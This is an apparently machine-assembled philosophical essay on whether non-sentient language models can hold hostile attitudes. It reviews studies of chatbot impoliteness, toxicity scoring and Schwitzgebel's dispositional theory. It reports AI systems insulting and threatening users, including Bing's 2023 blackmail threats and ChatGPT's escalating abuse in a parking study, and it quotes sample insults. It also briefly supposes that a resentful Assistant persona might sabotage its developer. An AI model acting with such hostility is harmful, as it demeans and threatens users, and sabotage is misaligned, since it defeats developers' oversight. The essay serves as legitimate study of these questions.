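# Hostile dispositions in language models without felt states

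## Language models, felt states and the question of hostility

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. The public chat assistants from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies run on such models. Most of the assistants' output is polite, but models have also produced insults and threats aimed at users and text that demeans whole groups of people, sometimes in recurring patterns. Hostile output here means any text from a model that insults, threatens or demeans a person or group, or wishes them harm, whatever caused it. Among people, such words often come from anger, hatred or contempt. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what, if anything, corresponds to these emotions in a system that may feel nothing.

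In an invented case, a user asks an assistant for the third time why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The assistant points out a missing bracket and then adds, "You are too stupid for this job, and whoever hired you should be ashamed." There are three ways to read this remark. On the attitude reading, the model has a hostile attitude towards the user, perhaps contempt, and the remark expresses it. On the as-if reading, the model behaves as though it had contempt for the user, and describing it that way helps to predict what it will write next but does not imply that the contempt is real. On the words-only reading, the model produced words that people find insulting, and it is a mistake to look for an attitude behind them.

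### How a language model produces a reply

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and other symbols. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the basic task as predicting which token is likely to come next in a sequence, assuming the sequence comes from the same source as the public text of the internet. The model outputs a probability for every possible next token, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁, …, wₙ), where w₁ to wₙ are the tokens so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next one. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps for each token in the reply.

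The same prompt can yield different replies because of the drawing step, known as sampling. Suppose a model has a one in ten thousand chance of answering the spreadsheet question with an insult. Someone who tests the question fifty times will almost certainly see only polite answers, but a service that handles ten million similar questions a day will send out about a thousand insults. We therefore can't learn much about how often a model is hostile from one hostile reply or a short run of polite ones.

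Sampling also makes it risky to infer a model's past states from its reply. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. When a player asks a chat assistant to think of an object and gives up after some questions, the assistant names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the player regenerates that last reply, the assistant sometimes names a different object that also fits, because it never settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues grant that a system that writes hidden notes to itself before answering could do so. The same caution applies to a reply such as "I have despised you since your first message". The model need not have been in the past state this describes, and a second sample might give a different account of the same conversation.

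In pre-training, the first of two main stages in building an assistant, a language model learns to predict a huge body of human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post from Anthropic, the developer of the assistant Claude, argues that doing this well requires the model to represent people. In its example, a short story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To continue the story sensibly, a model has to keep track of what each of them wants and believes. Human writing also contains feuds, slurs and threats, so a good predictor has to be able to continue those too.

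In post-training, developers train the model on dialogues between a user and a character called the Assistant, rewarding helpful, accurate responses and discouraging harmful ones. This produces a persona, the character the model presents in its replies. Marks and colleagues distinguish this character sharply from the network that produces it, much as one would distinguish a character in a novel from the author. Some developers also train for particular traits and a particular manner. The RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes this practice as largely unexplored in the public literature as of mid-2026, so outsiders know rather little about how companies shape their assistants' temperament.

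The system prompt and the conversation can both shift the model's default persona. The system prompt is a block of instructions, normally hidden from the user, that the company running a service usually places before the conversation. It may tell the model to be formal or to play a sarcastic pirate. The user's messages and the model's replies follow, and the model predicts from all of this text, called the context. As the context grows, it can extend the original character or overwrite it, and Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user can cause this unintentionally. Their example is Microsoft's Bing search assistant, which threatened users with blackmail and professed love to them in February 2023.

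Several causes could have produced the same spreadsheet insult, word for word. The system prompt may have specified a rude character. The user may have been abusive ten messages earlier, and the model continued in the same hostile tone. Training may have left the model with a tendency to scold people who repeat themselves. Or the model may have sampled an unlikely token, and the rest of the sentence followed from it.

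### The arguments behind the readings

The words-only reading is tempting to anyone who knows how a model produces text. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives this reading its most radical form, arguing that a model's outputs could have literal meaning only if the model had certain kinds of intention, which it cannot plausibly have. If this is right, the sentence about the spreadsheet user does not literally mean that he is stupid, even if it hurts him.

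A more common argument is that a model "just" predicts the next token, so attitudes are not needed to explain anything it does. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, thinks this is too hasty. Almost any complex system can be described at several levels, and a complete account of someone's neurons would not rule out that she was angry. This reply is sound, but as Shevlin accepts, it only removes an argument against attitudes in language models and does not provide one for them.

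Experiments can address another version of the sceptical case. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "robustness strategy" for attempts to show that a model's humanlike behaviours are not robust and so give no good ground for treating it as having a mind. For the insult, this means checking whether the model still produces it after small changes. If the model is rude when the user writes "again" but courteous when he writes "once more", contempt looks like a poor explanation of the rudeness.

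The as-if reading tries to keep what is useful in psychological talk without committing to real mental states in the model. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers uses the terms "quasi-belief" and "quasi-desire". A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour can be interpreted as showing that belief, which leaves open whether it really has the belief. The same approach can be extended to other attitudes, such as quasi-contempt. Shanahan and colleagues offer a related account based on role-play. They hold that when a user coaxes threats or abuse out of a model, the model is playing a kind of character found in its training text, and has no true voice for the user to expose.

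Both versions have a weakness. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, observes that ELIZA, a simple chatbot from 1966, could be said to quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, although the difference between ELIZA and a modern model does not seem to be one of degree. By the same reasoning, a few lines of code that print an insult after every third question might count as quasi-contemptuous. Because the label applies so easily, what matters is how rich and steady the pattern behind it is. Shevlin raises a different difficulty for role-play. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own beliefs and intentions explain the performance. If a model has none, something else must explain why its characters are so coherent. Training on human stories explains part of this, but it less easily explains an assistant that keeps one manner while it searches the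 web, takes in new facts and works with other programs.

That difficulty is one of Shevlin's reasons for taking the attitude reading seriously, at least for beliefs, desires and intentions. He argues that we often ascribe these based on stable behaviour, as when we say that a friend who avoids meat and campaigns against farming believes that eating meat is wrong. He calls such concepts "shallow" because they depend little on how a system works inside. Pain, nausea and emotion are "deep" concepts, tied to particular bodily and neural machinery, and he doubts that they apply to language models. Contempt and hatred do not fit neatly into either group, because people use the words both for brief emotions and for stances that last for decades. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein divide the question of machine beliefs and desires differently, asking whether models have internal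 representations and whether they have dispositions to act. Agreement does not seem close, and Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, trace the disputes over these systems to much older disagreements about what language and cognition are.

### Felt states and sentience

A state is felt if there is something it is like to be in it. Pain and nausea are felt states, and so is anger as people know it. A system is sentient if it has felt states of any kind, and non-sentient otherwise.

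People disagree about whether any language model is sentient. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine publicly claimed that the company's model LaMDA was conscious, and few if any experts agreed with him. Opinion has since become more mixed. Shevlin describes researchers as deeply divided, and Marks and colleagues report that Anthropic finds it plausible, though highly uncertain, that AI systems have conscious experiences. Shevlin also cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was conscious.

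Asking a model what it feels does not settle whether it feels anything. People often write about their feelings, so a system that learned to predict their writing will produce sentences like "I am furious with you" whether or not it feels fury. Models' descriptions of themselves can also be plainly false. A Claude model that Anthropic had put in charge of a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie.

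The working assumption from here on is that language models are not sentient. Nobody has proved this, and later evidence could overturn it. The assumption rules out felt anger, the most familiar explanation of hostile words, so that any other explanations can be examined. As Shevlin notes, psychologists already study unconscious attitudes and biases in people, and they explain insect behaviour without first deciding whether insects are conscious. This precedent is weaker for states such as pain, which many would define partly by how they feel, and hatred may turn out to be closer to pain than to bias.

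Hostility could be harmful even if language models have no felt states. Marks and colleagues argue that if a model comes to represent its Assistant character as mistreated and resentful, this could lead the Assistant to sabotage its developer, whether or not the Assistant is conscious.

### Being angry and despising someone

A woman despises her former business partner, who cheated her. She still despises him when she is asleep and not thinking about him. Her contempt is then a dispositional state, meaning that she tends to respond in certain ways under certain conditions. If someone mentions his name at breakfast, she will sneer, and if he applies for a job with a friend of hers, she will advise the friend against hiring him. When she hears his name and fumes, she is in an occurrent state, one that is going on now. The distinction also applies to things without minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia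 of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates it with salt, which is soluble in water even when none of it is dissolving.

Whether a non-sentient system can have a dispositional emotion depends partly on what the emotion is a disposition *to do*. According to Stout (2022), in *Dormant and active emotional states*, most philosophers take it to be a disposition to enter the occurrent emotion. The sleeping woman's contempt would then be a readiness to feel contempt, and if the occurrent emotion has to be felt, a non-sentient system could not have the disposition. Stout rejects the majority view. He holds that dormant anger and active anger are the same state, just as an engine that can drive a car at 100 miles an hour keeps that power while it is switched off and while the car strains against a brick wall. On his account, the state may show itself in expression and behaviour, and need not be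 a tendency to produce a further, "actual" emotion. This removes one obstacle to attributing contempt to a non-sentient system, but it does not establish that the attribution is correct, because Stout is writing about human emotion and also questions the claim that dispositional states have no subjectivity.

Stout also distinguishes between being prone to an emotion and being in a state directed at someone, which helps with the spreadsheet case. Othello is a jealous man, meaning he becomes jealous easily, and he is also jealous of Desdemona, which is a state directed at her. A model that turns abusive with anyone who repeats a question is more like an irritable person than like someone who despises this particular user.

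We also cannot infer a person's dispositions from what they profess. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal yet often acts and reacts as if they were not. In his view, this person makes the occurrent judgement that the races are equal but neither clearly has nor clearly lacks the dispositional belief. A model's denial of ill will towards a group could similarly fail to match its dispositions, though the notion of sincerity may not apply to a model.

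Language models have no exact counterpart to the sleeping woman. A trained network computes nothing between requests, but it keeps whatever tendencies training gave it. What a model picks up about a user during a conversation usually lasts only as long as that conversation, or the memory file attached to the user's account. Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a single thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If so, any contempt in the spreadsheet reply might belong to an entity that exists only for the twenty minutes of that conversation.

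Three questions remain open if language models feel nothing. The first is whether a recurring pattern of hostile output can amount to an attitude or only resemble one. The second is how to measure such a pattern and whether to attribute it to the trained network, the persona or the single conversation. The third is where the comparison with human hatred and contempt stops being accurate.

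## What makes a text hostile and how it is scored

To measure a pattern of hostile output, a researcher first has to decide which texts count as hostile. Insults, threats, demeaning remarks and wishes of harm all count, whatever caused them. The text must attack a target, and merely displeasing the target is not enough.

In the spreadsheet example, the assistant could also have given replies that only look hostile, or that hide their hostility. "This formula is wrong, and so were the last two" is blunt criticism. The user may dislike it, but it is about his formulas and it helps him. "Damn, that bracket was hard to find" contains a swear word but isn't aimed at anyone. If he asks for a translation of a letter in which his landlord calls him a parasite, the assistant has to include the insult, but is only reporting it. "I'm sure you did your best, but perhaps a colleague who is comfortable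 with numbers should take over" is polite contempt, which demeans him without using a rude word. A list of banned words would flag the swearing and the translation but miss the contempt.

Reasonable readers will disagree about whether "You keep making the same mistake" is hostile, because it is partly about the work and partly about the person. A line that a model writes for a bully in a story is hostile text because it insults the character it addresses, but that doesn't settle whether the model itself has a hostile disposition.

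How a researcher separates blunt from hostile language can greatly change the measured rate of hostility. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classifies how users address AI systems in a large set of conversations. It rates 81.5 per cent of users as "blunt" (terse commands with no softening) and 0.9 per cent as "rude" (dismissive, condescending, hostile or demeaning language). If the two categories were merged, more than four in five users would count as impolite. These figures describe users' language, but anyone who scores AI replies faces the same choice.

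### Formulae and implied impoliteness

Jonathan Culpeper, a linguist at Lancaster University, distinguishes two kinds of impoliteness. Conventional impoliteness uses formulae that speakers of a language already associate with offence, such as "you" followed by an insulting noun, or "you ought to be ashamed". When the impoliteness is what he calls "implicational", the hearer has to work out the insult from the words and the situation.

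*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026) describes three main triggers for implied impoliteness. The first is saying something that plainly breaks the normal rules for giving information, as when the talent-show judge Simon Cowell calls someone the worst singer in the world without having heard all the others. The second is using a polite formula that clashes with its context, as in "thank you for ruining my day". This second trigger covers most sarcasm. The third is using words that are neutral in themselves but wrong for the occasion, as when a child tells a parent to be quiet.

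Most impolite language between people uses conventional formulae. Tantucci and Culpeper cite an earlier study of disputes in religiously aggravated hate crime, in which 89.3 per cent of the impolite utterances used explicit conventional forms, and a study of YouTube comments, in which the figure was 93.5 per cent. A method that counts formulae will therefore catch most human abuse. The abuse it misses is not necessarily mild. Indirectness usually makes polite language more polite, but a small study by Culpeper suggested that hearers judge unconventional insults more harshly than conventional ones.

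### ChatGPT in five parking disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper studied whether ChatGPT returns rudeness as people do. They hold that an insult creates a kind of debt, so the insulted person feels pressure to return one of similar weight. They used five real arguments over parking that people had filmed and posted on YouTube under labels such as "rude" and "nasty".

They gave ChatGPT 4.0 the transcript of an argument up to a certain turn and asked for "the most plausible response" by one named speaker to another. They then repeated this with the next turn of the human argument, so that they had a ChatGPT line to compare with each human one. After each line, they asked ChatGPT to explain its choice. ChatGPT sometimes asked them to confirm that the abusive material was for an academic project and was not meant to cause harm.

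To score the turns they used a formula from Culpeper, Tantucci and Field (2025), in *Impoliteness reciprocity online*:

score = (2 × impolite constructions) + impolite words + personalisation + scaled word count

Constructions are the conventional formulae. Personalisation adds one point if the turn aims its negative remark at "you". The last term is the turn's length in standard deviations above or below the average. Leaving length aside, "idiot" scores 3, because it is a conventional insult (2) and an impolite word (1). An expletive in front of it raises the score to 4, and "you" in front of both raises it to 5.

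One turn from a car park illustrates the formula. A passer-by tells a driver that her mouth is disgusting, that she ought to be ashamed and that her grandchildren are listening. The turn scores 4 for two constructions, 2 for two impolite words, 1 for "you" and 2.6 for its length of 24 words, for a total of about 9.6 (the paper prints 9.5). Another speaker's one-word "No" scores −1.3 because it is so short.

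The formula can also score a polite turn higher than an insult. A one-word "idiot" is as short as "No", so its full score is 3 − 1.3, or 1.7, while a courteous apology of 24 words would score 2.6 for its length alone. Tantucci and Culpeper acknowledge that the formula measures the effort a speaker puts into an impolite turn, not how offensive people find it. Length makes some sense as a measure of effort, but because the formula includes it, a high score is not always a sign of hostility.

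The score also leaves out implied impoliteness, which the two authors coded separately. In one dispute, a man confronts a driver about his parking, and the driver asks what it has to do with him. The real man swore at the driver and called him and others like him an obscene name. ChatGPT's line for the man was "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate", which implies that the driver is inconsiderate. The line contains no impolite formula, no impolite word and no "you", so it scores close to zero. The polite contempt in the spreadsheet example would earn at most one point before length is taken into account, while "You are too stupid for this job" earns four.

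The study's appendix gives the main estimates, each with a 95 per cent credible interval. This range contains the true value with 95 per cent probability if the statistical model is right.

| What the estimate describes | Estimate | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Impoliteness score, human turns minus ChatGPT turns | 0.53 | 0.08 to 0.97 |
| Impolite words per turn, human minus ChatGPT | 0.26 | 0.12 to 0.40 |
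| Implied impoliteness, human minus ChatGPT (log-odds) | −1.25 | −1.79 to −0.74 |
| Reciprocity, human minus ChatGPT | 0.10 | −0.44 to 0.65 |
| Change in ChatGPT's score per turn | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |

The humans were ruder overall, averaging about 1.6 points a turn against about 1.0 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT relied far more on implication, with implied impoliteness in an estimated 27 per cent of its turns and about 9 per cent of the human ones (converted from log-odds). ChatGPT's lines also became ruder as the arguments went on, and the later ones include "Say that again you speccy little gobshite" and a threat to scratch a car with a key. In one case ChatGPT was ruder than the person it stood in for, a second driver who had actually said "Excuse me" and "Could you move please?". ChatGPT had her say "Jesus, get a grip — it's a parking space, not a war zone".

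### How much the parking study supports

Two of the intervals in the main text are wrong. It gives 0.1 to 0.14 for the rise per turn, which excludes the estimate of 0.08. The appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the main text probably omits a zero. The main text also gives 0.04 to 0.73 for the gap between humans and ChatGPT, but the appendix lists that interval for a different quantity. With the correct intervals, both effects are still in the same direction, but both could be very small. Fifteen more turns of argument would add 0.15 points to ChatGPT's score at the low end and about two points at the high end.

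The study covers only five arguments, all about parking, and one version of ChatGPT. It includes a single ChatGPT reply at each point in an argument, so it can't show how often ChatGPT would have written something milder if asked again.

The rise is also hard to interpret. Tantucci and Culpeper take it as a sign that a hostile conversation gradually overrides ChatGPT's training to be polite. But ChatGPT read the human transcript at every step, and face-to-face disputes of this sort tend to heat up, so its later lines were replies to angrier people. The statistical model includes the turn number but not the rudeness of the remark ChatGPT was answering, so it cannot separate the effect of a long hostile history from that of the latest insult.

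The claim about reciprocity is weaker still. Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that ChatGPT, like the humans, kept its rudeness in balance with the preceding turns. Their evidence is an estimate of 0.10 with an interval from −0.44 to 0.65. That interval is consistent with humans and ChatGPT reciprocating equally, but also with a difference larger than 0.53, the gap they count as a finding. The sample is too small for the failure to detect a difference to establish that there is none.

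The score may also overstate how much ruder humans were than ChatGPT, because it omits sarcasm, the kind of rudeness ChatGPT used most. Culpeper's earlier work suggests that hearers find sarcasm at least as offensive as swearing. If so, the true gap may be smaller than 0.53 points. Ratings from people who did not know which lines came from ChatGPT would help settle this.

The prompt is the main limit on what the study can show about attitudes. The researchers asked ChatGPT what an angry man in a car park would plausibly say next, so it was not defending itself. Its explanations treat the task as a forecast, referring to the "projected reply" and to the options open to speaker C. Tantucci and Culpeper cite a 2025 study by Quan and Chen in which ChatGPT 4.0 became less engaged, but not clearly rude, when researchers were rude to it directly. The parking study still shows that ChatGPT could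 write escalating abuse, despite its safety training, when the task called for realism.

In their introduction, Tantucci and Culpeper write that phrases such as "ChatGPT expresses impoliteness" are a convenience and are "not to attribute agency to the system". Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, opens by claiming that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge". It also quotes the study as referring to a "desire" for "payback", whereas the accepted manuscript refers only to enacting "forms of accountability". Revenge involves remembering a wrong and wanting to repay it. The researchers counted formulae, insulting words and sarcastic remarks, which could not show whether a system wanted to repay anything.

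### Tests of newer models

The version of ChatGPT in the study is out of date, and Tantucci and Culpeper note that version 5 already existed when they were writing. Evidence on newer models comes from a different kind of experiment, *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026), which ran multi-turn debates in Bangla with models including Gemini, DeepSeek and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. On an escalation scale that goes up to 5, every model averaged between 1.02 and 1.05 but reached 5 in some match-ups. A particular word usually triggered the escalation, and four severe slurs and obscenities each averaged 5 across all sixty of their match-ups.

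Many debates that scored 5 got stuck in repeated moralising or refusals, so the score did not necessarily mean that a model had returned the abuse. New slurs appeared in other debates, mostly ones that began with mild or ambiguous slang and hardly escalated. Gemini produced 37 of these slurs, gpt-oss-120b 27 and DeepSeek 12. A researcher who tracked only escalation would have missed most of the abusive language. As in the parking study, the words a model had just read strongly affected how hostile a debate became.

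### Toxicity classifiers

Hand-coding like Tantucci and Culpeper's is slow, so researchers who need to score thousands of replies use automatic methods. The older method is the toxicity classifier, a program trained on texts that people labelled abusive or acceptable. It scores how likely a new text is to belong to a category. OpenAI offers a classifier of this type for moderating ChatGPT's responses, with categories that include violent, hateful and sexual content.

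Classifiers are inexpensive to run and consistent, but their scores depend on what the labellers noticed and how much context the program receives. A classifier that receives only the translation of the landlord's letter cannot distinguish the landlord's words from the assistant's. Polite contempt may pass unnoticed because it shares few words with the abuse in the training examples. *Reducing Conversational Escalation in Large Language Model Dialogue with Nonviolent Communication Constraints* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) observes that safety research has concentrated on explicit harms, such as toxic content, and has paid less attention to replies that unintentionally inflame a conflict. Such replies can contain nothing a classifier would call toxic. In the paper's simulations, one model talked to another that played users with varying degrees of resistance. Instructions based on Nonviolent Communication,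 a method for resolving conflict, reduced the escalation.

Hostility is also hard to measure when it is rare, because false flags can outnumber correct ones. The service in the earlier example produces a thousand insults among ten million replies a day. A classifier that catches every insult but wrongly flags one polite reply in a thousand would also flag about ten thousand polite replies. Only about one flagged reply in eleven would be an insult, so a raw count of flags would make the model look about eleven times as hostile as it is.

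### Model judges and the "evil" rubric

The newer method is to have a second language model score the reply. The researcher gives this model judge the question, the reply and a rubric (a written description of the trait to look for), and the judge returns a score, often from 0 to 100. Unlike a fixed classifier, a judge can apply a new definition as soon as someone writes it down, and it can take the question into account. Researchers are studying whether models recognise impoliteness well enough to do this. Uppsala University's *Can ChatGPT recognize impoliteness?* describes a journal article on the subject by Marta Andersson and Dan McIntyre. Tantucci and Culpeper also mention a 2024 study in which models did poorly at spotting unintentional insults because they avoided firm conclusions about what a speaker meant.

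The rubric's wording determines what the score measures. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) reprints a widely reused set of rubrics from a 2025 project on "persona vectors", patterns of internal activity that correspond to traits. The rubric for "impolite" covers condescension and harsh phrasing, but also curt or overly direct language and a lack of pleasantries. "This formula is wrong, and so were the last two" could therefore earn a fairly high score. Anyone who uses that score to measure hostility will also count bluntness.

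The "evil" rubric goes further, because the judge must assess whether a reply seeks to harm or manipulate people or make them suffer "out of malice and hatred". These words name states of mind, but the judge has only the text. If a man who hates his neighbour and a novelist writing a villain produced identical threats, a judge given the same question about both would have no basis for scoring them differently. The judge can estimate how far a text reads like the work of a malicious person, which is useful and fits the as-if reading well. But a score of 90 for "evil" is not evidence that the model has malice or hatred, since those terms come from the rubric and were there before the judge saw any reply.

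"Evil" in this sense also differs from hostility. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the trait with a question about a neighbour's lost wallet and the reply "Take the cash and return only the empty wallet". This advice would hurt the neighbour, but it is more greedy than hateful, and it insults and threatens nobody. In another of the paper's examples, a character called Alex uses calm language throughout to advise someone to stay cold towards an anxious colleague so that the colleague will try harder to please.

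Moskvoretskii and colleagues sorted "evil" texts by apparent motive, using four types from the psychologist Roy Baumeister: harm as a means to an end, harm for pleasure, harm in the name of an ideal, and attacks by people whose pride has been hurt. Human annotators checked a small sample and marked thirteen texts as harm as a means to an end and six as harm for pleasure. Much of the text that such a rubric labels "evil" therefore does not read as malice for its own sake.

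*Cooking Up Politeness in Human-AI Information Seeking Dialogue* (2026) also brings in mental states, but through a model's statements of its own intent. The researchers used Culpeper's categories to script an impolite user, played by one model, who asks another model for help with recipes. They told the first model to label each of its turns with the politeness strategies it contained and the "pragmatic intent" behind it. These labels are convenient for sorting the turns, but the stated intent is more text from the same model, and models' accounts of themselves can be false.

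Human checks on model judges are limited. Moskvoretskii and colleagues showed two people pairs of texts in which the judge had scored one text below 20 and the other above 70. For "evil", one person agreed with the judge on 28 of 30 pairs and the other on 29 of 30. For "impolite", they agreed on 28 of 30 and 37 of 38. The judge can evidently distinguish very rude texts from harmless ones. The test did not cover scores between 20 and 70, where blunt criticism and polite contempt are likely to fall. That range includes 50, the researchers' cut-off for counting a text as showing the trait. Agreement also could not confirm malice behind a text, since the human raters also had only the words to judge by.

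Some studies don't check their automatic scores against human ratings. Razdan and Balamurugan say nobody validated theirs this way, but they did compare two model judges on replies scored for four other traits, such as flattery and apathy. The judges' scores correlated strongly, at 0.89, and differed by about ten points on average, but the judges sometimes disagreed about the direction of an effect. On five pairs of replies from one small model, a change to the model's internal processing raised flattery by 18 points according to one judge and lowered it by 10 according to the other. A study of hostile output that relies on a single judge could report either result with no sign of a problem.

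## Attitudes as patterns of dispositions

We need a theory of attitudes, as well as a count of insults, to tell whether a set of texts amounts to contempt. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, argues that to have an attitude is mainly to be disposed to act, think and feel in the ways people regard as characteristic of it. Some attitudes also have an extra condition. For example, nobody can know that it is raining unless it is raining, however closely their dispositions match those of someone who knows it.

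The theory covers attitudes of every kind, so it also covers hostility. Schwitzgebel's examples include beliefs and desires, as well as resenting someone, being angry with someone, hating jazz and having a "bad attitude" about school.

### How a profile works

A woman who despises her former business partner sneers at his name and warns friends against hiring him. She expects his new company to fail, and she feels distaste when she sees him across a restaurant. Schwitzgebel calls a cluster like this a "stereotype", meaning the properties people would regard as characteristic of someone with the attitude, even if they had never thought about it before. For example, few people have considered what a nerdish love of squids involves, but most could quickly suggest squid pictures on the wall and strong feelings about octopuses.

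A stereotype contains three kinds of disposition. Behavioural dispositions concern what a person does and says, such as the warning to friends. Cognitive dispositions concern the other mental states she enters, as when she hears that her former partner has joined a committee and concludes that the committee is worthless. Phenomenal dispositions concern what she feels, such as the distaste in the restaurant. Many earlier theories of this type gave priority to outward behaviour. Schwitzgebel treats felt dispositions as equally important, because we care about people's private reactions as well as their conduct.

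A disposition shows itself only when nothing interferes. If the woman is civil to her former partner at a funeral, the occasion explains her civility, and she may still feel contempt for him. Schwitzgebel also distinguishes a capacity from a tendency. A husband may be able to work through the tensions in his marriage but not tend to do so. Contempt plausibly requires a tendency, and the parking study showed only that ChatGPT has a capacity for abuse.

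What someone says about their own attitude is only one part of the profile, and sometimes a small one. Schwitzgebel describes a man who believes he is God's gift to women. The man may never say so, even to himself, but he expects women to welcome his advances and quickly forgets the times they don't.

Schwitzgebel calls his theory superficial because it holds that surface patterns, rather than brain states or internal mechanisms, determine which attitudes someone has. He supports this with two imaginary cases. In one, a future brain scan finds a sentence in Andi's head that translates as "giraffes are born six feet tall", but Andi would guess three feet if asked and would be surprised to learn otherwise. Schwitzgebel denies that she believes the sentence. In the other, visiting aliens trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, plan how to get more molybdenum, and feel a pleasant swelling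 in their shoulders when they succeed. He thinks we should say that they value molybdenum over gold, even if they turn out to be made of solid balsa wood.

Schwitzgebel stipulates that the aliens have conscious experiences, and the swelling in their shoulders is part of the pattern. The case suggests that a creature can have attitudes whatever it is made of, but it gives no support for attributing attitudes to machines that feel nothing.

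Many people only partly match a profile. Alfred, for example, owes his career to an older manager, Bertie, who has since left in disgrace. Alfred would react gratefully if Bertie turned up looking rumpled and insecure, but resentfully if Bertie looked sleek and confident. Schwitzgebel says Alfred is "kind of" grateful. Schwitzgebel thinks that once we have described how Alfred would react in each situation, there is no further fact about his gratitude to discover.

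A single outburst may not amount to an attitude. Schwitzgebel calls a state a "wraith" when it has the feel of an attitude but almost none of the dispositions, as when a man sincerely professes a love that will not affect anything he does. A non-sentient model that writes "I despise you" once, and then helps the user as carefully as before, has almost none of the dispositions and lacks the feel as well.

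### The argument for hostile attitudes in models

Suppose an assistant demeans lorry drivers. It makes them stupid in stories whose plots do not require it. It marks down a job application on learning that the applicant used to drive a lorry, and when a user describes a road accident it presumes that the lorry driver was at fault. All this happens in fresh conversations, under many different wordings, and no system prompt asks for it. Schwitzgebel's theory suggests an argument that a model like this could have a hostile attitude:

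1. To have an attitude is to match, closely enough, the profile of dispositions that people associate with it.
2. A language model can match the behavioural and cognitive parts of a hostile profile.
3. A system can match a profile closely enough without the felt part.
4. Therefore, a language model can have a hostile attitude.

The claim about behaviour and cognition depends partly on what counts as behaviour. Schwitzgebel notes in a later paper, *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, that if attitudes required bodily action in a shared world, a system that only handles text could never have one. That requirement seems too strict for contempt, which people express largely in words. An assistant that sorts job applications can also do most of what a contemptuous recruiter could do to a lorry driver.

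Schwitzgebel defines cognitive dispositions through their links to behaviour and to experience, so a non-sentient system lacks some of them. It cannot be disposed to brood over a slight, for example, if brooding includes feeling sore about it. It can have only the cognitive dispositions that show up in behaviour, such as a disposition to draw a conclusion and act on it.

For what remains, Schwitzgebel coins the term "belief*", pronounced with its asterisk, which is belief minus any commitment to consciousness. A language model has a belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it

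- consistently says so when asked directly;
- often says so when the fact bears on something else it is writing;
- rarely denies it or professes ignorance;
- commonly draws the obvious consequences when they matter to its answer;
- keeps to all this unless it meets new evidence.

A similar definition would work for contempt*. The assistant would have to consistently rate lorry drivers low when asked about them, belittle them when they came up in other tasks, rarely credit them with skill or good sense, and carry the low rating over into advice and decisions. The assistant in the example meets most of these conditions. It is unclear whether it would also speak ill of drivers when asked directly, and safety training might well prevent it. On Schwitzgebel's theory, not speaking ill of them would be a modest gap in the profile, much like the silence of the man who thinks he is God's gift to women.

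Real models have often been less steady than this. Schwitzgebel reports that ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs and sometimes the reverse. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then a few lines later correctly concluded that the answer was cobalt. He concluded that these models had no beliefs* on such matters, though they were very stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France. Newer models have since replaced both models, but his results show that the claim about behaviour and cognition needs checking for each model and each target, because a model can be consistent about one thing and inconsistent about another.

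### Contempt without feeling

The argument depends mostly on the premise that a system can match a profile without the felt part. Cases of cold contempt seem to support this premise. Suppose a surgeon has never lost her temper with a certain colleague, but she sends him no patients, reads his papers only to find the mistakes, and calmly says he is a fool if someone asks. Most people would readily say that she despises him, and would still say so after learning that her pulse never rises.

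But a calm person still has feelings. The surgeon would probably feel faint distaste if she had to sit next to her colleague at dinner, and some annoyance if he won a prize, so her contempt does include some feeling, even if it is mild.

Now imagine that she would feel nothing about her colleague under any circumstances, although she loves her children and enjoys music. I suspect people would disagree about whether she despises him. Schwitzgebel's theory explains why they might, because it lets us give one part of a stereotype more weight than another, depending on our interests. A hospital deciding whether to let her review his work needs to know how she will treat him, and for that purpose "she despises him" is accurate enough. Her husband, who wants to know what she feels, might find "despises" misleading.

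A non-sentient system is a more extreme case, since it has no feelings about anything. We could defend the premise by treating the missing feelings as excused. Schwitzgebel accepts such excuses for missing behaviour, so a paralysed man can believe that his house is on fire without running from it. But paralysis blocks a response that the man would otherwise make, and a non-sentient system has no feelings to block.

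A better defence appeals to the way we talk about animals. We say that a dog believes there is a bone by the tree, although the dog will never say so and may not have our concept of a tree. Schwitzgebel suggests that we tacitly agree to disregard the linguistic part of the stereotype, and perhaps we could disregard the felt part for language models in the same way. But he explains that the practice is harmless for dogs because nobody is misled into thinking they can talk. Plenty of people do think that chatbots feel things, so telling them that an assistant despises lorry drivers could easily mislead them into thinking that it feels contempt.

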